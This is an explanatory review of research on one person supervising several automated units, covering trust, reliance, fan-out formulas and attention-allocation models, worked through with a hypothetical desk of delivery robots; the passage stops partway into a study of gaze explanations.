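# Operator reliance and attention allocation when one person supervises several automated systems

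## The supervisor's task and the terms used to describe it

In supervisory control, a person directs a computer, which runs a machine from moment to moment. The person sets goals, watches, and occasionally steps in. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a draft chapter on military command, write that the operator sends commands and receives feedback intermittently, and that between these exchanges the computer runs the process through its own sensors and actuators. Crews of highly automated aircraft and missile batteries work this way. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) has published a description of the job that includes planning the automatic operation, programming the computer and monitoring what it does.

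Much of the research on supervising automated systems comes from robotics and from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The task is harder when one person supervises several machines, because the operator has to divide attention among them as well as judge each one.

### Five delivery robots

In a hypothetical example of the supervisor's task, one operator sits at a desk and oversees five robots that deliver parcels along city pavements. Each robot plans its own route and steers itself. The desk has a map showing where the robots are, a status light for each robot, and a camera view that the operator can open for one robot at a time. The operator can also take over any robot and drive it with a joystick.

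For most of an hour, none of the robots needs the operator. Then Robot 2 reaches a pavement closed by roadworks, stops, and sends a request for help. The operator opens its camera, drives it around the barrier and switches it back to automatic. This takes two minutes, during which nobody is watching the other four robots.

Robot 4's position estimate, meanwhile, has slipped by one street. The dot on the map still follows the planned route and the status light is still green, but the robot is moving away from the customer. The software has detected no fault, so it sends no request. The operator will find out only by opening the camera and noticing the wrong shop fronts. This is a silent failure, and it is why an operator cannot simply wait for requests and answer them in order.

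### Two decisions that affect each other

The operator has to keep deciding which robot to look at, which researchers call attention allocation. Cummings and colleagues describe it as balancing time limits against the importance of tasks that keep changing. For example, Robot 4, already one street off course, gets further away while the operator deals with Robot 2.

The operator also has to decide, for each robot, whether to leave it in automatic control or take over. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) treats this as a choice under uncertainty, since either the automation or the person driving by hand may fail. The operator makes this choice repeatedly, and each round changes what they know at the next one.

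One connection between the two decisions is the operator's time. An operator who drives Robot 2 by hand has less attention for the other four robots, so every takeover is also a decision about where to look.

The other connection is that trust affects how much information the operator gathers. Lee and See (2004) describe trust and use as a closed loop in *Trust in automation*, a review that much later work draws on for definitions. People may check highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing even when faults occasionally occur. Suppose Robot 4 has delivered every parcel for a month, and the operator now trusts it enough to open its camera perhaps twice a shift. Those checks provide nearly all the operator's evidence about Robot 4, so the belief that it is working well rests on less evidence each week.

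Distrust can sustain itself in a similar way. After three bad mornings, the operator starts driving Robot 2 by hand. An engineer repairs its route planner overnight, but the operator cannot notice the improvement because the planner is off whenever the operator is driving. Lee and See write that people are unlikely to use a system they distrust, so they gain little reason to trust it more.

The strength of this loop depends on the type of automation. Gao and Lee distinguish automation whose quality is always visible from automation whose quality is visible only in use. Air traffic controllers can see how well a radar is working even when they do not accept its information, whereas people can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter only by running a job through it. A delivery robot has both kinds of automation. An obstacle detector that draws boxes on the camera image is like the radar, and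 the steering is like the sorter.

When an operator supervises several units, though, using a unit is not enough to learn about it. Robot 4 spends the whole day in automatic control, but the operator rarely looks at it and so still knows little about it. This is the biggest difference between supervising five robots and supervising one. The dynamic models of reliance do not need to account for it because they were built mainly around a single unit.

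### Trust and self-confidence

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. The agent can be a machine or another person. In experiments, researchers usually measure trust with a rating.

The definition of trust as an attitude draws on a scheme from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator who believes that Robot 3 rarely gets stuck trusts it, so intends to leave it in automatic control, and does so. Any of these steps can fail, so the switch settings alone can be misleading about the operator's trust. An operator who trusts Robot 3 may keep driving it by hand because setting up the automatic route would take longer than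 finishing the trip. The same operator may distrust Robot 2 but leave it in automatic control because Robot 5 has stopped in the middle of a road.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust differently, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is an intention. Lee and See call this the most widely used definition. *Trust Us*, a later paper on trust in AI, connects the two definitions by treating the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. So an operator could think equally well of Robot 3 on two trips and still plan to watch it more closely on the one where it carries medicine. The attitude definition seems more useful for research on supervision because an experimenter can collect the rating and the behaviour separately and then test how well one predicts the other.

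Lee and See also distinguish three grounds on which people trust a machine. Performance is what the machine has done so far, such as Robot 4's month of deliveries. Process is how it works. An operator who knows that the robots navigate by satellite will expect trouble between tall buildings. Purpose is what the designers built it for. A new operator has no record to judge by and may base their trust in the robots entirely on the manual.

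Self-confidence is the operator's attitude about how well they would do the task by hand. Gao and Lee treat it as a state that shifts from moment to moment, unlike self-efficacy, which psychologists regard as a lasting trait. Self-confidence matters because the operator compares it with their trust in the automation. An operator with only modest trust in Robot 2 may still leave it alone if they expect to drive it worse themselves.

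Capability is how well the robot, or the operator controlling it by hand, can do the task at a given moment. It is distinct from both attitudes. For example, an operator may mistakenly feel sure of driving well over a video link that lags by a second.

### Workload and situation awareness

Workload is the demand that the task places on the operator. Researchers measure it by asking for a rating, by adding a second task and seeing how much performance on it suffers, or by recording the share of time in which the operator is busy. These measures can disagree. Cummings and colleagues also review bodily signals such as brain waves, heart rate and blinking, and warn that these are noisy and vary widely between people. They adapt the Yerkes-Dodson law, an old psychological curve on which performance is best at a moderate level and falls off on both sides, so an operator whose five robots need nothing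 all afternoon may also perform poorly.

Situation awareness is the operator's up-to-date understanding of what the units are doing and what will happen next. The standard account, which Cummings and colleagues take from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels. The operator perceives the relevant cues (Robot 4's camera shows a bakery), comprehends what they mean (there is no bakery on the route, so the robot is on the wrong street), and projects what will happen next (it will reach the main road in about four minutes). An operator can manage one level and fail at the next, for example by seeing the bakery but not realizing that the robot is on the wrong street.

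Operators' awareness of the system's state is hard to measure. One technique asks them questions about it during the task, but Cummings and colleagues note an unresolved concern that the questions may disrupt the work, or that operators who expect them may behave differently. Asking operators to rate their own awareness avoids the interruption but has a worse flaw, because an operator who has missed a robot's failure does not know it and will give a high rating.

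### Reliance and compliance

Reliance is behaviour, and the literature uses the word for two different behaviours.

In research on process control, and in the models that grew out of it, reliance means leaving the task to the automation. The standard early experiment is Lee and Moray's, from 1992. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes how participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, and could set each of the three to automatic or manual. An experimenter can measure reliance in such a study from the switch settings, typically as the share of time a controller spends in automatic. Gao and Lee use the word this way. So do Lee and See for most of their review, though they add that real reliance is often a matter of degree, because automation can have many modes between fully on and fully off.

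Research on alarms uses the word reliance in a different sense. Joachim Meyer suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that people's trust in a warning system might have two dimensions, which he later described in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* as two forms of response. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means neither checking nor taking precautions while it is silent. Compliance is also used for acting on other things a unit reports, such as adopting its forecast.

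Studies in which people fly simulated drones while an automated aid monitors the gauges generally follow Meyer. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) used a simplified version of that task, and its design shows how to measure reliance when operators don't switch the automation on or off. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred and also had to notice when a gauge left its safe range. For some of them, an automated voice announced gauge failures. The experimenters measured joystick errors before any announcement or failure. Someone who relies on the aid has no reason to look at the gauge during that time, so extra joystick errors suggest that the person is checking it anyway.

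An operator can score high on one measure of reliance and low on the other. Suppose Robot 3 runs in automatic control all day, but the operator opens its camera every minute even though its status light is green. The operator is relying on the robot completely by the process-control measure and hardly at all by the alarm measure. A finding that some change "reduced reliance" may mean that people took over by hand, or that they left the unit running and looked at it more. With five robots, looking more at Robot 3 is an attention problem because it takes time from the other four.

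### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means leaving more to a unit than its capability warrants, as happened with Robot 4. A standard example on a larger scale is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, described by Lee and See. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Under-reliance means refusing or overriding a unit that would have done the job well. Cummings and colleagues cite reports, which they call anecdotal, that soldiers in Afghanistan made too little use of their unmanned ground vehicles because they distrusted them. This example is weaker than the ship, not only because the reports are anecdotal but also because the soldiers' caution was under-reliance only if the robots would have performed well under those conditions, and soldiers' accounts of distrust do not show whether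 they would have.

Researchers in the same literature often call these two errors "misuse" and "disuse" and trace them in part to trust that does not match capability. Lee and See call this match "calibration" and distinguish it from "resolution," which is how finely a person's trust separates good units from bad ones. An operator who rates all five robots seven out of ten may be right on average but still not know which robot's camera to check.

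A missed failure does not by itself prove over-reliance. Lee and See report Neville Moray's argument that checking takes time and failures may be rare, so even the best possible schedule of checks will miss some of them. This argument is stronger when the operator supervises several units than when there is only one. An operator who looked at Robot 4 every thirty seconds would have caught the wrong turn, but might also have left Robot 2 standing at the roadworks for half the morning. Whether the operator relied too much on Robot 4 depends on what else needed attention at the time.

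### From one machine to many

Early work on supervisory control concentrated on how a person and a computer should share a task. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators and sensors, including vehicles that could do part of the work themselves. Their scale, still a common reference point, ranks automation in ten levels by how much of a task the machine does, regardless of how many machines there are.

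Lee and Moray's plant already had one person choosing among three controllers. When Lee surveyed where the technology was heading in *Emerging challenges in cognitive ergonomics* (2001), researchers were studying people in charge of two to ten agents, Lee's term for units that act with some independence. Lee expected that number to grow to hundreds, as in swarms of small robots exploring a planet or software agents searching large collections of data. With that many, Lee argued, the operator has to divide attention between individual agents and the behaviour of the whole group, and someone watching one level can miss a problem at the other.

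The five delivery robots fall within the range of two to ten. Fan-out is the number of units one person can run at once, and it determines whether one operator could take on a sixth robot or a tenth.

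## How many units one person can run

Whether the operator at the delivery desk could take on a sixth robot depends mainly on two durations. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must spend on a robot to restore good performance. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot then performs acceptably without attention. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each robot needs 15 seconds of help and then runs for 90 seconds by itself. A useful delivery robot would need far less help.

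### The basic formula

Each robot goes through a cycle of 105 seconds and occupies the operator for 15 of them. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this share of the operator's time the robot attention demand:

attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

For the delivery robots it is 15/105, or one seventh. The other six sevenths are free time, which the operator can spend on other robots. If every robot takes up a seventh of the operator's time, seven robots take up all of it, so fan-out is the inverse of attention demand:

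fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) reach the same formula in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* by counting how many interactions fit into one neglect time. If Robot 1 can run for 90 seconds without help and each interaction takes 15 seconds, the operator can attend to six other robots before Robot 1 needs help again. Adding Robot 1 itself, which is the "plus one" in the formula, gives a total of seven.

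This derivation assumes identical robots that do independent jobs and need help in a perfect rotation. It also keeps the operator busy for the whole shift. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Since 70% of seven robots is 4.9, a cautious employer would assign each operator no more than four.

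Fan-out also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot's effectiveness as a curve that falls with the time since the operator last attended to it. Neglect time is how long the curve stays above a chosen threshold, so a stricter threshold means a shorter neglect time and fewer robots per operator. A designer can also raise fan-out without getting any more work done. For instance, a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so the operator can ignore it for longer, but it also takes longer to finish its task. A more capable robot may not help either if the operator needs ten minutes to write its instructions.

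For a mixed fleet, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Suppose three robots have the usual 90 seconds of neglect time and 15 seconds of help, while a fourth also needs 15 seconds of help but can run alone for only 40. Helping the other three takes 45 seconds, so the operator gets back to the fourth robot five seconds late and the fleet fails the test. Yet the four robots occupy only about 70% of the operator's time. The test is stricter than necessary, because an operator who visited the fourth robot twice in each round could manage all four.

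### Counting the robots that are moving

Neglect time proved hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first put a simulated robot at a random place in a maze, gave it a random goal, and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were consistently longer than the neglect times they saw when people ran the robots. Videotapes showed users spotting dead ends and redirecting robots before they got there. Users also set short, safe goals because they did not trust the robots to get around small obstacles. They often watched a robot while it moved, and that time did not count as neglect even though the robot was working.

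Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, AT, which runs from a command until the robot either stops making progress or receives another command. Their version of the formula is:

fan-out = AT / IT, where AT = O × IT + NT

O is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also working. A car moves almost the whole time someone is steering it, so O is close to 1. Its neglect time is close to zero, so activity time barely exceeds interaction time and fan-out is about 1, meaning one person can drive only one car. A factory robot does nothing while an engineer sets it up (O = 0) but may then run for months. This version gives the same answer as NT/IT + 1 when O is 1, and one fewer when O is 0, because a robot standing still for repairs does not count as working. The delivery robots' fan-out is therefore between six and seven, depending on O.

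Fan-out could be measured directly by adding robots until performance stops improving, but Olsen and Wood judged this impractical because every fleet size needs many runs. Instead, they gave each user 18 robots, more than anyone could handle, and counted how many were moving on average. Interaction time was harder to measure because most of it is spent thinking, so they divided activity time by fan-out and called the result interaction effort.

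This makes the formula true by construction, so they needed another way to test it. They built three kinds of robot. A "simple" robot stops at the first obstacle, a "bounce" robot bounces off and keeps trying, and a "plan" robot works out a route around the obstacles within its sensor range. If the formula is right, interaction effort should be the same for all three, because they have the same user interface.

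The first users were paid students working alone, and some of them made little effort. Olsen and Wood then had people race for cash prizes, eight at a time, to find ten targets in a maze. They measured much higher fan-out in these races.

| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Effort | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Effort | Fan-out, 35% obstacles, small display | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 3.06 | 1.84 | 2.88 | 1.12 | 4.48 |
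| Bounce | 2.94 | 2.77 | 3.36 | 3.38 | 2.47 | 3.47 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 2.88 | 9.09 | 2.69 | 3.97 | 3.63 |

On the full-size display, interaction effort did not differ significantly between the robots, although fan-out varied more than threefold. The small display forced users to scroll around the maze, and effort rose by 25% to 46%, so the measure is sensitive to a worse interface. But effort rose most for the simple robots, which the formula does not explain. Olsen and Wood suggest that when fan-out is barely above 1, the job changes because the user spends nearly all the time issuing commands to one robot and hardly any time planning.

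When Olsen and Wood made the bounce robots five times faster, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, as expected, but interaction effort also fell, from 3.51 to 2.53. Their explanation is that the user has to check all the robots and pick one, remember what it was doing, work out a solution and enter the command, and that picking and remembering take longer when more robots are running. An interaction time measured with one robot will therefore be too short for a fleet, and the formula will overestimate how many robots one person can run.

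Planning also raised fan-out in a search-and-rescue task in *Plan or not* (2014), but only from 1.66 to 2.30. In Olsen and Wood's denser maze, planning robots had three and a half times the fan-out of simple ones. How many more robots an operator can run when the robots are more intelligent depends on how many of the problems in a particular job the robots can solve.

### Measuring neglect with a second task

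Crandall and colleagues wanted to predict what a team would do without running the whole team. In their method, the operator works with one robot for as long as they like, then clicks a button. The computer locks them out of that robot for a randomly chosen period and gives them something else to do, such as two-digit sums or a second robot. When the operator returns, the experimenters can see how far the robot's performance has dropped and how long it takes to recover.

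Performance is the robot's progress towards its goal, as a fraction of the progress a robot moving perfectly at top speed would have made. Many repeated trials produce two curves, one showing performance falling while the operator neglects the robot and the other showing it rising while the operator attends to it. The researcher picks an acceptable level of performance and reads the neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT) from the curves.

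In the main simulation, 40 students drove robots through mazes in 120 ten-minute sessions. Some steered with a joystick, some told the robot what to do at the next junction, and some gave it a list of waypoints. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot with waypoints was still performing at about 40% of capacity, while robots under the other two schemes were at or near zero. The joystick brought a robot back to peak performance fastest but had almost no neglect time.

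The comparison was less clear-cut when eight users controlled a real robot in a condemned building, with Tetris as the second task. Junction-by-junction control reached higher performance than waypoints, but that performance decayed faster. Crandall and colleagues attribute the difference from the simulation to the robot's inaccurate estimate of its own position, which sometimes put waypoints in the wrong place. Such errors lower performance even when neglect time stays long.

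Crandall and colleagues then tested whether the curves could predict how a team of robots would perform. Thirteen people supplied the measurements, and 24 others each managed three robots until the team had collected nine goals. Predicted and observed completion times agreed closely in simple mazes, although the researchers note that the data were not statistically significant. In complex mazes, some predictions were badly off because the robots were not fully independent.

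### Adding the time that robots wait

The basic formula assumes that a robot gets help as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell list three reasons it may have to wait. During an interaction, the robot waits while the operator works out what is wrong and sends a command. It may also wait in a queue while the operator is busy with another robot, or because the operator has lost situation awareness and has not noticed the problem.

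They count the interaction wait as part of IT. The other two add up to the wait time, WT, which goes into the denominator:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If the delivery robots wait 10 seconds on average, fan-out falls from 7 to 90/25 + 1 = 4.6. The wait is shorter than the repair itself, but it reduces the number of robots one operator can run by more than two.

Cummings and Mitchell applied the correction to a simulation in which one person supervised four armed drones on a mission against air defences. The drones flew themselves, while the operator changed routes when something unexpected happened and gave the commands to arm and fire. Including wait times cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and lost situation awareness was the largest source of waiting. Even in a highly automated mode, where the operator only handled exceptions and queues should have been short, capacity fell by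 36%. The remaining wait was the time before the operator noticed a problem, as with Robot 4's wrong turn.

The correction has a weakness when used for planning, because wait time grows with the size of the fleet. If the delivery robots' running and repair times vary randomly around averages of 90 and 15 seconds (with exponential distributions), and the operator notices every call at once, standard queueing theory predicts that a robot needing help will wait an average of about 8 seconds in a fleet of four and about 24 seconds in a fleet of seven. The drone simulation always had four aircraft, so its wait times would probably be too short for a fleet of ten. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as an upper limit, not as an accurate prediction.

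False alarms also take up the operator's time. In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010), Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues proposed a new version of the fan-out metric for humanoid soccer robots because the standard one leaves out false alarms. If each delivery robot also raised one false alarm per cycle, and the operator took five seconds to dismiss it, the operator would spend 20 of every 105 seconds on each robot and could run about five.

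### Robots that depend on one another

All these formulas treat the robots as independent. Suppose that two delivery robots carry a wardrobe between them, so that when either one gets stuck, both stop. If each gets stuck at random, once every 90 seconds on average, the pair runs for an average of 45 seconds before stopping. If the operator takes 15 seconds to free the stuck robot, they can run 45/15 + 1 = 4 pairs, three of which will be moving on average. The operator therefore needs eight paired robots to keep six moving, compared with seven independent ones.

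Cooperation demand, the operator time spent coordinating robots with each other, has a larger effect. If freeing one robot shifts the wardrobe and the operator must spend another 15 seconds repositioning its partner, interaction time for the pair doubles. The limit drops to 2.5 pairs, with only three robots moving on average. A neglect time measured on a single robot would not reflect this, because the second repair is needed only when the robot has a partner.

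Dependence between robots can also make the operator's job easier. In Crandall and colleagues' three-robot test, people finished complex mazes much faster than the model predicted when all or most of the robots used junction-by-junction control. Any robot could collect any goal, so the operators did not have to keep every robot working. They stationed robots in different parts of the maze, waited for a goal to appear near one of them, and ignored any robot in a region where no goals appeared.

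These were also the cases where the model predicted that two robots would do as well as three. It correctly identified that the operator was overloaded, but it could not represent how a sensible person responds to overload.

### When the operator misjudges the robot

Olsen and Wood's users pulled robots back before the robots needed help. Olsen and Goodrich had noticed the same thing, and wrote that the effect of trust on neglect time needed further study. Measurements of how long people leave a robot alone therefore reflect both the robot's ability and the operator's opinion of it.

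In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) replace neglect time with two measures, the time a robot can operate self-sufficiently and the time the operator estimates that it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound, the potential fan-out, which an operator could reach under ideal conditions. Actual fan-out falls further below this bound as the gap between the operator's estimate and the robot's ability widens.

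In the delivery robot example, fewer robots run if the operator either underestimates or overestimates how long a robot can manage alone. With an accurate estimate of 90 seconds, an operator with seven robots keeps six running while helping the seventh. An operator who believes the limit is 45 seconds returns to each robot after 45 seconds, which leaves time for only four robots, with three running at any moment. If the operator believes the limit is 180 seconds, each of the seven robots runs for 90 seconds, stands idle for 90 more, and then gets its 15 seconds of help. On average, only about 3.2 of the seven are running, even though the operator has plenty of time to spare.

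The older formula can overestimate fan-out for the overconfident operator. A researcher who timed that operator's absences would record a neglect time of 180 seconds and calculate a fan-out of 180/15 + 1 = 13. The more the operator overestimates the robots, the higher the predicted fan-out, even though fewer robots are actually working. In Perkins and colleagues' model, the robot's own running time limits the predicted fan-out.

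To test a model like this, an experimenter has to record the operator's estimate separately from the robot's ability. Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025), in *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed*, describe two escape-room simulations that allow this. In the simpler one, the player directs robots to find coloured keys and carry them to locks before time runs out. While working with a robot, the player estimates how long it will run alone. The player then cannot see the robot, only a countdown and a projected path based on that estimate. The robots move in straight lines at a set speed, so the software can calculate exactly how long each one could run. It also counts the active robots every second.

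The other simulation has walls, traffic and locked rooms. Its robots can accept a queue of commands, plan routes and, in some trials, send messages when they have no task or cannot get through. A robot's self-sufficient time is partly an estimate here. If the player interrupts a robot, the computer adds the time the robot would have taken to finish its planned path, assuming it would not have needed to replan. Heavy traffic can make that estimate wrong.

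In the doctoral dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) tested the model in three successive experiments. It predicted measured fan-out significantly better than the older models, which overestimated it. Perkins concludes that fan-out depends on how well the robots' capability matches the operator's attention strategy, and that greater autonomy alone does not raise it. This fits the arithmetic above, where doubling a robot's running time does not raise fan-out if the operator still returns at the old interval.

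*Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), from the same research program, tested the new model under uncertainty from the environment, the robots' behaviour and interactions with the robots. The model again predicted fan-out more accurately than two older models. It also stayed within its upper bound after the researchers corrected all the models for measurement error, whereas the older models have no such bound.

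Perkins also extended the model to group commands. The older formulas count one interaction per robot, so they can't account for an instruction sent to several robots at once. If a 15-second command could direct five delivery robots as a block, an operator running seven blocks would control 35 robots. Perkins found that group commands were necessary for running large numbers of robots, but that they measurably reduced the operator's view of each robot and control over it. A robot that strays from its block is then harder to notice and correct.

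The direction of these results is more reliable than any specific fan-out value. Both simulations count any active robot as performing acceptably, so a robot carrying the wrong key to the wrong door still raises the score. Hiding the robots isolates the player's estimate, but it also prevents the quick glances that real operators use to correct a bad estimate.

### Why a scheduling study found room for more robots

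In a 2007 Carnegie Mellon thesis, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, Mau found that the largest team one person can manage always equals or exceeds the fan-out formula's estimate. This seems to contradict Cummings and Mitchell, and later Perkins, who found that the formula overestimates that number.

Much of the conflict arises because Mau asks how large a team can usefully be, whereas Perkins counts the robots that are active at a given moment. The formula describes an average cycle, but real running and repair times vary. In the queueing example, an operator with seven robots is idle about 18% of the time, while at other times several robots are waiting at once. An eighth robot fills some of the operator's idle time. The average number running rises from 4.9 with seven robots to 5.3 with eight and 5.7 with ten, but it can never exceed six. A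 team larger than seven therefore gets more done, even though fewer robots are running on average than the ideal cycle would allow.

The extra robots spend much of their time waiting, which may be acceptable when they are handling parcels. Cummings and Mitchell warn that waiting can lead to system failure when drones are on a time-critical mission.

The two sides also assume very different operators. *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, the earlier work by Mau and Dolan behind the thesis, assumes that the operator follows a computer-generated list of which robot to help next. Each robot reports its need for help and has an exact figure or accurate estimate for how long the repair will take. All tasks are independent and equally important. The results come from simulations, so nobody overlooks a robot or misjudges how long it can run. Perkins's players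 had to devise their own strategy and could be wrong about the robots. Mau's result is therefore the better guide to what a fleet could achieve with reliable requests and a good list, while Perkins's shows better what people achieve when they must judge for themselves.

### Watching robots and answering their calls

Working systems have often fallen far short of either figure. Mau and Dolan wrote that NASA's two Mars rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, needed several hundred people, including dozens who monitored and controlled them around the clock. In 2008, Cummings and Mitchell wrote that it normally took several people to run one unmanned vehicle, although in simulations one person had controlled up to 12 aircraft or eight ground vehicles. Perkins, Sevil and Johnson still put current practice at one robot per person or fewer, but their source is a 2005 article on search-and-rescue robots.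 That article is poor evidence about newer fleets, such as driverless taxis, whose vehicles can call a remote worker when they need help.

Perkins, Sevil and Johnson call this kind of role a help desk, and the attention-demand formula shows why it allows much higher ratios. Suppose a driverless taxi needs 30 seconds of help every half hour. Its attention demand is 30/1,800, or one sixtieth, so the limit is 60 taxis per operator. If the operator must also look at each taxi for five seconds every minute, in case it has a problem but hasn't called for help, these checks take a twelfth of the operator's time per taxi, five times as much as the help. Total demand rises to a tenth, and the limit falls to ten taxis.

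The higher ratio is safe only if the taxis reliably detect their own problems, because a silent failure like Robot 4's produces no call. Calls may also arrive together. If a closed road stops ten taxis at once, the last one waits four and a half minutes while the operator deals with the other nine, even if average demand is low.

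## How operators divide attention among units, and whether directing it helps

An operator who has to notice failures that trigger no alert, as well as respond to requests for help, needs a way to decide where to look next. Psychologists studied that decision using instrument dials long before one person could supervise a fleet of robots. Dials suit these experiments because the experimenter knows exactly how fast each one changes and when it leaves its safe range.

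### Looking more often at what changes faster

John Senders ran the best-known dial experiments in the 1950s and 1960s. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) treats attention as a single channel that handles one source of information at a time. While looking at one dial, an operator becomes less certain about the others, partly because their pointers keep moving and partly because the memory of the last reading fades. The operator looks at a dial again once uncertainty about it passes a critical level.

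How soon that happens depends on the dial's bandwidth, the highest frequency in its pointer's movement. Senders borrowed a theorem from signal processing, by which an observer needs at least 2W evenly spaced samples per second to fully capture a signal with a bandwidth of W cycles per second. Someone who looked only once per cycle at a pointer swinging steadily back and forth would always see it in the same place and conclude that it wasn't moving.

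Each look also takes time, and a precise reading takes longer than a rough one. The share of the operator's time that one dial takes up is the number of looks per second multiplied by the length of a look:

share of time = 2W × (K × log₂(A/E) + C)

A is the typical size of the pointer's swings and E is the error the operator can tolerate, so log₂(A/E) is the amount of information in one reading, in bits. K is the time needed to absorb one bit, and C is a fixed time for moving the eyes and settling them on the dial. The operator's workload is the sum of the shares for all the dials, and the operator cannot keep up if it exceeds 1.

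For example, an operator watching four dials with bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 cycles per second must take a total of 2.4 readings per second. In this example, each reading takes 0.1 seconds per bit (K) plus a fixed 0.2 seconds (C). If the swings are eight times the tolerable error, a reading contains three bits and takes 0.5 seconds, so the dials require 1.2 seconds of attention every second, which is impossible. If the operator can tolerate errors half the size of the swings, a reading contains one bit and takes 0.3 seconds, and the total falls to 0.72 seconds.

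Senders tested the theory with four dials of these bandwidths. As Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter recount in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (2018), five students watched the dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. The number of looks per second was close to 0.05 + 2.44W, a slightly steeper line than the predicted 2W. Later experiments with six dials, including two very slow ones, produced a much flatter line, 0.18 + 0.61W. On that line, the fastest dial got about half the looks the theory requires, and the slowest got more than three times the required number. People may have kept returning to the slow dials because they forgot where the pointers were. They may also have judged each pointer's speed and position together, which halves the number of looks they need, but that would apply equally to four dials.

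Most operators do not need to follow every movement of a pointer. They do what Senders and colleagues call check-reading, which means noticing only whether a value is still acceptable. The best time to look again then depends on the last reading, because a pointer close to its limit needs another look sooner than one in the middle of its range. Senders could not test this because the equipment of the 1960s did not record eye movements and pointer positions together. Eisma and colleagues were able to test it by showing 86 students videos of six moving dials. Their results were very similar to Senders's, but the chance of a look also depended on the pointer's position and speed at that moment.

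A person needs peripheral vision to notice that a pointer is moving fast before looking at it. *Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023) tested this by hiding every dial except the one the participant was looking at. The 33 participants then failed to distribute their attention effectively, so some of what had looked like learned knowledge of each dial was probably a response to movement at the edge of vision. However, these participants could learn only from a series of one-minute videos, while Senders's six-dial participants had trained for at least ten hours. The operator at the delivery desk is similarly limited, because the desk shows only one camera view at a time.

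### Salience, effort, expectancy and value

People have reasons to look at something besides how fast it changes. In an early study of 40 pilots landing aircraft, Paul Fitts and colleagues interpreted frequent looks at an instrument as a sign that it was important. Neville Moray later suggested that the pilots may have looked at those instruments because the pointers moved fast. Fitts had not recorded how the pointers moved, so there was no way to tell from the data which explanation was right.

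Christopher Wickens and colleagues included both causes in the SEEV model, which is named after its four factors, defined here as in Eisma and colleagues' 2018 paper. Salience is how much something stands out from its background, as a flashing light does. Effort is how far the eyes or head have to move, and it makes a look less likely. Expectancy is how often the operator expects something to change in a given place, which corresponds to Senders's bandwidth. Value is how important it is not to miss a change. The dial experiment supports the effort factor, since people came closer to the theoretical looking rates when the fast dials were in the middle of the display than when they were at its edges.

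The scores below for three delivery robots are invented. One simple way to combine them is to add each robot's salience, expectancy and value, then subtract its effort. Each robot's share of the operator's looks is its total divided by the sum of all three totals.

| Robot | Salience | Expectancy | Value | Effort | Total | Share of looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 2, in a crowded market | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 50% |
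| Robot 3, carrying medicine along a quiet street | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 37.5% |
| Robot 4, on a quiet street, its camera buried in a menu | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 12.5% |

If Robot 4's status light starts flashing, its salience might rise to 3, which would raise its total to 4 and its share of the operator's looks from 12.5% to 36%. But if the robot drifts one street off course while the light stays green, its scores don't change and its share stays at 12.5%.

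The model predicts where people will look, which may not be where they should look. Expectancy and value reflect the job, while salience and effort depend largely on the display. If only expectancy and value mattered, Robot 4 would get 27% of the looks. Moving its camera out of the menu would close part of the gap between that share and the one the full model predicts, without any advice to the operator.

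### The reasons people give for looking

Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, asked people to explain their own gaze, because eye trackers record where someone looks but not why. Twelve novices each watched eight minutes of prerecorded video of two robots at work in a kitchen, a living room or a hallway. The screen showed six views, three per robot, from the ceiling, the robot's head and its gripper. Afterwards, software replayed selected moments when the person's gaze had moved from one view to another, and the person explained why they had left the first view and why they had gone to the second.

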